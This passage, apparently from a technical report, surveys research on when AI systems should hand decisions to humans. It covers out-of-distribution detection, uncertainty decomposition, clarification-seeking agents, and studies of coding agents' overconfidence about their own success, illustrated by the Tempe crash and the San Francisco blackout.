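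Ovadia and colleagues reported a similar problem in genetics. They trained classifiers to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

Li and colleagues also examined alternatives to confidence, including measuring how far the network's internal representation of an input (its features) lies from those of the training data. This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from familiar ones. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. Adding networks to an ensemble doesn't supply the missing features, and the networks may all give the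 same wrong label.

Another option is to model how probable each input is and hand over the improbable ones. Li and colleagues show how this can fail, using inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value −3 is rare among familiar inputs, but about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. The value 1.5 is fairly common among familiar inputs, but 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar ones. A rule that hands over improbable inputs would hand over −3 and keep 1.5, even though −3 is more likely to be familiar and 1.5 more likely to be unfamiliar if both kinds of input are equally frequent. A better choice requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

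A designer can supply that idea by training the model on examples of "anything else", but those examples have to resemble the inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar classes.

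A system can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the correct label is new, from covariate shift, where the input looks different but the correct label is still available. Their language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted 95 to 96 percent of pairs taken from image captions and 83 to 88 percent of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The threshold almost completely failed to detect that the caption pairs were unfamiliar. But these pairs pose the same kind of question as the training data, and if BART answers them correctly, its high confidence is appropriate and a handoff would waste a reviewer's time.

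The critique is therefore strongest for semantic shift, where every confident answer is an error. Under covariate shift, a handoff rule requires confidence to follow accuracy, but it doesn't require the model to detect the shift. This is why ensembles can perform well in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs and still be, in Li and colleagues' view, the wrong tool for finding new classes. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection, but they argue that better detection on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the model has learned what will distinguish the next unfamiliar input.

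They give autonomous driving as an example of a setting where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how such a case can reach a human too late. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the case page from US accident investigators at the NTSB, an Uber test vehicle was under automated control, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman walking across a lit road at night. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive summarised the investigators' findings. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its developers had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", failed to predict her path, and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. According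 to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system alerted the operator a second later.

The repeated relabelling could have been an early sign that the system was failing to interpret the situation. But the findings point to a gap in the design, and these accounts give no evidence that a confidence score was above a threshold. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, so an earlier alert might not have been enough.

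### Why the errors arrive together

Errors on familiar inputs usually have many unrelated causes, so their number changes little from day to day. A shift in the inputs is a single cause that affects many cases at once. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, it makes about 50 errors a day and almost never more than 80. Now suppose 2 percent of its decisions are wrong on 19 days out of 20, and a software update makes 62 percent wrong on the other day. The average is still 5 percent, but that day has 620 errors.

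A confidence of 0.95 for every decision is perfectly calibrated over those 20 days. With a handoff cost of 1 and an error cost of 10, the threshold is 0.9, so the system acts on every case. On an ordinary day, the total cost of acting is 200, compared with 1,000 for handing everything over. On the day of the update, the cost of acting is 6,200, and handing over every case would reduce it by 5,200. This is another example of grouping regret, with days as the groups. A designer who tested the system only on ordinary days would find it right 98 percent of the time and slightly underconfident.

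If confidence does fall when the inputs shift, many handoffs arrive at once. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and normally hands over 20 of them to a team that can review 40. An unusual event raises handoffs to 200 an hour. After two hours, 320 cases are waiting, and the newest will wait eight hours for a decision. When the event ends, the team has spare capacity for only 20 cases an hour, so it needs another 16 hours to clear the backlog.

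The backlog also makes the threshold wrong, because it was set as if the time lost to each handoff were fixed. In the coding example, if waiting raises that time from 15 minutes to 45, the correct threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and most of the cases in the queue should not be there. But lowering the threshold during a shift in the inputs is risky because confidence scores are least reliable then.

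Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before choosing what to do. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A request at a single dark signal would have been a sensible precaution, but the power cut prompted many cars to make one at about the same time. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

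This account comes from Waymo itself and leaves out whether a confidence threshold triggered the requests. In a statement in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo attributes the gridlock primarily to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, rather than to the requests. The case is good evidence that one event can overload the people or systems that answer handoffs, but not that the cars were overconfident.

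The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. Remote assistance would struggle with this if it treated each car as a separate case or answered requests in the order they arrived. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo later began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts, which a car cannot get from a dark traffic signal.

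## Two kinds of uncertainty and which one calls for a human

A low confidence score doesn't show why the system is likely to be wrong. The reason matters for a handoff because a human can remove only some kinds of uncertainty. Researchers have tried to identify the reason by separating epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

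The usual method needs an ensemble of models and measures uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives the answer "yes" a probability p, the entropy of its prediction in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.08 bits when p is 0.99 and zero when the model is certain. In the decomposition that Lin and colleagues set out, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is the exact sum of two terms:

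entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them.

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in each model's own prediction. The disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, because models that had learned enough would agree. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is how much the entropy would fall on average if we knew which model to use. Three ensembles of two models show how these terms behave.

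| Probability of "yes" from the two models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, but the right answer is "no" | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A handoff rule that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish two models that both predict 0.5 from two models that contradict each other, since the average is 0.5 either way. The disagreement term distinguishes these cases. But no term in the decomposition detects an error that both models share, which is where a human could help most. Models trained on the same data can easily share errors.

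### What a handoff can gain

A human can improve a decision only if they know something the system doesn't, or can find it out. Suppose two models are asked whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. Both give 0.5, and no human could do better. Now suppose a user has told an agent to delete the old logs, and the agent can't tell whether that includes last month's. Both models may again give 0.5, but the user can say which logs they meant. Researchers often call both kinds of uncertainty aleatoric, because ordinary training wouldn't teach the model what this user meant. The decomposition gives the same result for both cases, although only the second calls for a human.

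*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best handoff rule for cascades, in which a cheap model answers some cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The result assumes nothing about the second model except that it has some chance of being right on each case, so it also applies to a human expert. The rule is the same as the earlier one for a developer who can be wrong, except that the expert's chance of being right, q, may now differ from case to case. The system hands a case over when the expert's advantage over it, q − p, is greater than c_h/c_w, so it also has to estimate how well the human would do on that case. With the 15-minute review and one-hour repair from the coding example, the advantage has to exceed 0.25. The chances of success below are invented.

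| Case | System's chance | Human's chance | Advantage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Act |
| Ambiguous instruction, sent to the user who wrote it | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | Hand over |
| Bug in a private code library, sent to its maintainer | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Hand over |
| The same bug, sent to a developer new to the library | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Act |

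Even a perfectly calibrated system gives all four cases a confidence of 0.5. Refusing to bet on the coin may be better than betting, but the system can refuse without a human. Handing the coin toss to a human wastes 15 minutes, and acting on the ambiguous instruction wastes about 14.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove that a handoff rule based on accurate confidence does as well as the best rule, at every rate of handoffs, if ranking cases by the system's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert. The two orders match, for example, when the expert is equally reliable on every case. They argue that confidence is highly competitive in many ordinary classification tasks.

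Sending a human the cases where the system is least confident can fail when the human is a specialist. Suppose a developer can review 100 of 200 patches. On the 100 payment patches, the system is right 70 percent of the time and the developer 98 percent. On the other 100, which are for an old module that nobody understands well, the system is right 50 percent of the time and the developer 55 percent. With no review, 120 of the 200 patches would be right. The confidence rule sends the developer the old module's patches, which raises the total to 125. Sending the payment patches instead would raise it to 148.

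Random errors in the recorded answers also lead to wasted handoffs. If the label on a case is arbitrary, neither the system nor the expert can do better than chance, so a handoff triggered by low confidence gains nothing. When the inputs shift, the expert may be able to help, but the system's confidence no longer reflects p. In all three situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a separately trained deferral rule could do significantly better than confidence. Such a rule learns from past cases to predict the two models' relative performance. To train one for a human expert, the designer would also need records of the human's decisions, including some on cases that the system normally keeps.

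The kind of help worth requesting also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and looking up information or deferring to someone else when a fact is missing. If a software tool has returned unreliable data, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. Asking a question can take up much less time than handing over the whole task. If the user needs one minute to explain which logs to delete, and this raises the agent's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95, the expected time lost is 4 minutes, compared with 30 for acting without asking and about 16 for handing the task over.

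### Disputes over the distinction

The coin and the ambiguous instruction have the same label because "irreducible" depends on what information the system may still receive. *JUCAL* (2026), which keeps the distinction, defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that more examples of the same kind cannot remove, but notes that measuring more features can reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about the coin. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the uncertainty would count as epistemic. The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of the problem.

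Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning when an agent can talk to a user. Given only what the user has written so far, the doubt about which logs to delete is irreducible and therefore aleatoric, but the agent could ask, which makes it reducible and therefore epistemic. They discuss the view that the uncertainty remains epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking questions. On that view, the label depends on what the designer intends to do about the uncertainty, so it can't help the designer decide what to do.

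They also show that leading definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a learner has concluded that the probability of "yes" is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on where the input lies.

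Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty have a similar problem. When a model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains however much data it is trained on. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others don't because a curve could. A designer who accepted the first definition might keep sending such cases to a human indefinitely instead of replacing the model.

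*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the confusion to the use of two terms for many separate concepts, and proposes a framework based on decisions instead. This approach suits handoff rules well because the designer can ask who can reduce the uncertainty, by how much and at what cost, without classifying it as aleatoric or epistemic.

### Whether the two kinds separate in practice

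Even with the definitions fixed, the two estimates may carry almost the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy decomposition to 12 methods that produce a range of predictions for each ImageNet photograph. The rank correlation between the two terms, disagreement and average entropy, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. A rule that hands over the photographs with the most disagreement would therefore hand over largely the same ones as a rule based on average entropy.

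Some of this correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous photographs were also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that the two kinds of uncertainty should also be correlated in theory, because a model that has learned little about a subject can't reliably estimate how much randomness the subject contains.

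Elaborate uncertainty estimates helped little with the simpler task of abstaining on photographs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Most methods produced nearly the same accuracy at each rate of abstention, and only a few beat an ordinary network. These results cover only image classification, where researchers have labels from several people per image and can measure ambiguity by how much those people disagree.

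A company usually deploys a single language model, not an ensemble. Lin and colleagues point out that the disagreement term is then zero by construction. All the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Researchers have worked around this by training several variants of a model, or by writing several clarified versions of a request and comparing the answers. For the instruction about old logs, one version might specify logs older than a month and another logs older than a year. If the model confidently chooses a different action for each, the calculation is the same as for the models that gave 0.99 and 0.01. But the disagreement now indicates ambiguity in the request, not missing knowledge, so its meaning depends on what the researcher varied.

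Some evidence from the same experiments supports the distinction. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a method that measures how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training data. Its scores were unrelated to disagreement among human labellers and correlated only weakly (0.15) with an ordinary network's uncertainty. Two specialised tools may therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty where the entropy decomposition can't. However, the method had been tuned on the same distortions used in the test, at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. It was also poor at predicting which familiar photographs the classifier would get wrong, so it could only supplement a confidence score.

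In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) argues that models should represent missing knowledge explicitly. For example, if faces 1 and 2 of a fair die are hidden, an observer who can't tell them apart knows that one or the other comes up a third of the time, but knows only that the probability of a 1 is between 0 and 1/3. Manchingal's network likewise assigns belief to sets of labels, and the width of the resulting range of probabilities measures epistemic uncertainty. In tests of several kinds of model on small photographs, entropy closely followed ordinary confidence, while a measure based on this width was almost unrelated to it. A width score could therefore add information to a handoff rule, but its low correlation with confidence doesn't prove that it measures missing knowledge.

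Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label next, if researchers define them. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the distinction. It is less useful to an agent mid-task, which can't wait for a new model but may be able to ask a question.

### Rating the request separately from the action

Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification, the uncertainty caused by details the user left out, as its own category. They cite a finding that 56 percent of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film was released is ambiguous if it doesn't name a country, because the date varies.

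*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests a simple way for an agent to report this uncertainty. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, then rates the request's uncertainty from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and gives its confidence that the action will advance the task. If the request's uncertainty rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. All these ratings and explanations stay in the agent's history for later steps.

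Matsnev compared this prompt with two others that asked only for confidence in the action, one of which kept that confidence in the agent's history. Agents could ask for clarification under all three. He ran five language models on online shopping tasks and on household tasks in a text simulation, after removing details from half of the requests. A shopping request might omit the colour and material, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". When an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued.

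The main measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. The table shows results averaged over the five models and, for comparison, those of an agent that always asks.

| Prompt | F1, shopping | Accuracy, shopping | F1, household | Accuracy, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
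| Confidence kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Accuracy here is the share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The separate rating clearly outperformed the other prompts, and on the household tasks it also detected incomplete requests much better than chance. On the shopping tasks, it did no better on average than always asking, but results differed widely between models. GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83 percent of the incomplete shopping requests, and 69 percent of its questions were warranted. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11 percent of the incomplete requests.

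No single threshold suited every model, either. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks increased F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp but reduced it from 0.64 to 0.07 for GPT-5.1, which then almost never asked.

The experiment also doesn't show that the separate number caused the improvement. The confidence-only prompts included one sentence instructing the agent to seek clarification if a request was ambiguous. The new prompt instructed it to be meticulous, consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, and treat a choice between equally plausible alternatives as a warning sign. Those instructions might have increased the number of good questions even without a rating. A test with the same instructions but no number could separate the two effects.

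Splitting the uncertainty did not make the agents' confidence in their actions accurate. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the three prompts and five sets of tasks, and the model was overconfident in every case. A cost-based threshold that relied on such scores would be badly wrong, whether or not the agent had understood the request.

The extra ratings may also have made the agents worse at their tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, the success rate was 28.6 percent with confidence only, 27.8 percent when the confidence stayed in the history and 27.0 percent with the separate rating. Matsnev thinks the success rate fell because the agent used part of its limited reasoning budget to assess its uncertainty. In runs that failed only with the new prompt, he found long discussions of whether the request was complete, followed by little reasoning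 about the action.

This explanation is plausible, but the average difference is weak evidence for it. Each prompt had at most 2,500 runs, one per task, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.3 points between two prompts if the runs were independent. Individual results also moved in both directions. For GPT-5.1, the separate rating reduced success on simulated websites from 32.1 to 19.2 percent, while keeping confidence in the history raised success on ordinary shopping tasks from 31.9 to 41.8 percent. DeepSeek's success on household tasks with missing details fell further, from 54.0 percent with confidence only to 22.9 percent with the separate rating.

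Matsnev suggests training models to recognise incomplete requests instead of relying on prompts. He cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5 to 65.2 percent.

He also ran a control to test whether the agents' step-by-step confidence predicted failure at all. Combining GPT-5.1's confidence across the steps of a household task had seemed to predict success very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 depending on the prompt. When he replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94, because failed household tasks took more steps and the combined score fell as the number of steps grew. A score based only on the number of steps did better than the real confidence with all three prompts, reaching 0.96 to 0.99.

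Matsnev describes the combined score as a geometric mean, which should depend only slightly on length. But the random numbers gave an ECE of 0.565 where the agent succeeded 57.5 percent of the time, so the scores must have been close to zero. A plain product of many random numbers below 1 would be that small, whereas their geometric mean would be about 0.4. On the shopping tasks, real confidence predicted success somewhat better than random numbers or length did. On the household tasks, a designer could have mistaken the effect of step count for evidence that the agent's confidence predicted success. The final step count is also available only after the run ends, when it's too late to hand the task off.

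## How well AI agents predict their own success

A handoff rule needs the probability that an agent got the whole task right in order to determine whether the finished work needs a human. Programming is convenient for measuring how well agents estimate this probability, because automated tests can check whether a patch works.

### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were new around the end of 2025. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 percent. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success, so a weaker judge can't explain poor estimates.

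Before the work, the estimating agent had the task description and could read the code but not run or change it. After the work, it also had the finished patch but again ran no tests. In another version of this later review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Estimate | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
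| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

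The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. With 100 tasks, chance typically moves a success rate by about 5 points, but the gaps after an ordinary review are between 34 and 55 points. The errors are also mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62 percent of estimates for failed tasks were at least 0.7, while only 11 percent of estimates for solved tasks were below 0.3. A handoff rule with a threshold of 0.7, applied to the estimates from the ordinary review, would have accepted 72 percent of the failed patches.

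The AUROC values are much less certain. Kaddour and colleagues give no interval for the 0.51 Gemini scored after it had done the work, but with only 22 successes, the interval would probably be about as wide as the others. Most of the intervals include both 0.5 and values near 0.7, and an AUROC near 0.7 would be of some use. The study therefore shows that any ability the agents had to rank their own patches was modest, but it can't establish that they had none.

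For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after an ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the work because the correct setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The estimate rose to 82 percent after a review of the finished patch, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Even if the two kinds of estimate were equally good, all three models would differ in the same direction a quarter of the time.

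### Confidence during the work

A handoff is most useful before an agent has wasted effort, so Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of success after 25, 50 and 75 percent of each run's steps. Average confidence fell from 67 to 47 percent for GPT, from 87 to 67 percent for Gemini and from 58 to 17 percent for Claude.

Confidence fell almost equally on runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop gave little warning of failure. The averages for the two outcomes stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A rule that interrupted Claude whenever its confidence fell sharply would have stopped successful runs at least as often as failed ones. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but with 22 successes this could easily be chance.

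The falling confidence also made Claude look better calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the second, because its average estimate had dropped to 37 percent, closer to its actual success rate of 27 percent. By the last checkpoint it was underconfident. In the ordinary review of the finished patches, its average estimate was back up to 61 percent. With any fixed threshold, the share of the same tasks handed over would vary widely depending on when the system asked for the estimate.

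### Asking for bugs

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error for all three models. It also reduced the share of failed patches with estimates of at least 70 percent from 72 to 45 percent. One failed patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer found the change consistent with the surrounding code and estimated an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out and estimated 25 percent. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

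Lowering every estimate by the same amount would improve calibration but wouldn't help anyone choose between patches, so Kaddour and colleagues compared the drops on good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Gemini and Claude may have found real faults in their search, but the difference between good and bad patches is not statistically significant for either model.

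Combining the estimates made before and after the work involved a similar trade-off. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher produced GPT's best AUROC, 0.68, but its ECE was 0.44.

Checking whether different models agreed would have been misleading. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. A system that handed over only the tasks on which the models disagreed would have missed almost all the mistakes.

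Using a different model as the reviewer didn't remove the overconfidence either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated Gemini's patches an average of 23 points lower than its own, while Gemini rated GPT's patches an average of 19 points higher than its own. All these average ratings were still well above the success rates.

### Why rescaling did not make GPT's estimates useful

For GPT, a simple correction reduced ECE much more than looking for bugs did. Platt scaling replaces each score s with

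1/(1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

and chooses the numbers a and b that best fit past outcomes. It lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01.

The paper does not mention fitting the curve on some tasks and testing it on others, and an ECE of 0.01 would be suspiciously low for a test on new tasks. Even if GPT's true success rate were exactly 35 percent, a constant confidence of 0.35 would have an ECE of about 0.04 on another 100 tasks by chance. The 0.01 therefore probably measures how well the curve fits the tasks it was fitted to.

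Even if Platt scaling had passed a test on new tasks, the scores would separate good patches from bad ones no better than before. When b is positive, Platt scaling keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose the original scores of good and bad patches follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.58 means that the average good patch scores only 0.29 standard deviations above the average bad one. If 35 percent of patches are good, a patch that scores two standard deviations above the average bad one still has only a 48 percent chance of being good. A 75 percent chance would require a score about six standard deviations above that average, which practically never occurs.

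With a threshold of 0.75, the rescaled scores would therefore send every patch to a developer. Using the earlier figures of 15 minutes for a review and an hour for a repair, reviewing all 100 patches takes 25 hours, whereas merging them all would lead to 65 hours of repairs. A reviewer who could pick out the 35 good patches in advance would need only about 16 hours to review the rest. Rescaling can't save any of those additional nine or so hours, part of which are due to grouping regret.

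### What models assume about their own accuracy

Kaddour and colleagues asked for a number, but many agents never state one and just choose whether to act. In their escalation tests, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used such choices to infer a model's implicit threshold and its estimate of its own accuracy. Their main experiments used recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. They tested models including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, small versions of OpenAI's 2025 model, and models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

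Suppose a model escalates 70 percent of cases when the prompt says its accuracy is 60 percent, and 30 percent of cases when the prompt says its accuracy is 90 percent. A straight line through these points crosses 50 percent escalation at an accuracy of 75 percent, which is the model's implicit threshold. When the prompt gives no accuracy figure, the model escalates 40 percent of cases. That rate corresponds to an accuracy of 82.5 percent on the line, which is the model's inferred estimate of its own accuracy.

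The inferred self-estimates ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B, while every model's average actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. Some measured curves rose and fell instead of declining steadily, so one escalation rate could match several accuracies. The self-estimates are therefore rougher than the thresholds, which came from straight-line fits.

The thresholds ranged from 53 percent to above 100 and had little relation to the self-estimates. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model, but it escalated often because its threshold was above 100 percent. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was close to its true accuracy, but its threshold of 53 percent led it to act on many doubtful cases. A company that sees only how often a model escalates can't tell whether the model's confidence is low or its threshold is high. Correcting the model's confidence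 would also leave a badly placed threshold unchanged.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the threshold to 0.75 by telling the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. The prompt still gave an accuracy figure. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62 percent of cases without help, 64 percent when told the costs, 62 percent when allowed to reason at length and 79 percent with both. GPT-5-mini rose from 65 to 87 percent with both.

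Fine-tuning worked even better when the prompt included the accuracy figure. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to copy that figure, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose almost perfectly whether to escalate, including on the film data excluded from its training.

Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent on the hotel and loan data. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy and used an invented figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent. The 84 percent overstates how well the model did this, because a guess of 80 percent gives the same decision as the true accuracy whenever both are on the same side of the threshold. The test used six cost ratios, with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold of 0.75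 is close to the guesses, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

### How search and code tools change confidence

An agent can gather information before it rates its answer, which may make its confidence more or less accurate, depending on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The first answered without tools, the second had a prompt that let it use a tool, and the third was also trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

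| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

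Search made the model more certain of its wrong answers, and running code made it less certain. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool provides. A faulty program often stops with an error message, whereas a search usually returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then become more confident in its answer simply because it searched.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The model may also have been less confident with code because it struggled to use it. On AIME 2024, prompting the model to use code reduced its accuracy from 12 to 4 percent.

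The model trained to use code was also very overconfident on AIME 2024, with an ECE of 0.69. Its AUROC was 0.49, so its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The search-trained version of the same model had almost the same ECE on HotpotQA, 0.70. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the code-trained model's ECE was 0.15. Task difficulty appears to affect calibration at least as much as the tool does.

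Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to report better confidence, starting from the reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. That reward cut the three-billion-parameter agent's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43 to 22 percent, probably because the reward for trying is tiny on hard questions. An agent with a 0.2 chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2² = 0.04 if it answers with a stated confidence of 0.2, hardly more than the zero it gets for any wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

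The alternative reward gives a correct answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) points and a wrong answer −β₂q², where q is the stated confidence. A correct answer therefore earns at least one point, and a wrong answer earns at most zero. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true probability of success, p, and the expected reward is then p + p². With a 0.2 chance of success, an honest report gives an expected reward of 0.24. If the weights differ, the best report is no longer p.

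With this reward, the agent's accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5 percent and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but its ECE was still 0.30. The method also improved calibration in mathematics, though ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. All these agents had three to seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how tools affect much larger models.

### Newer models

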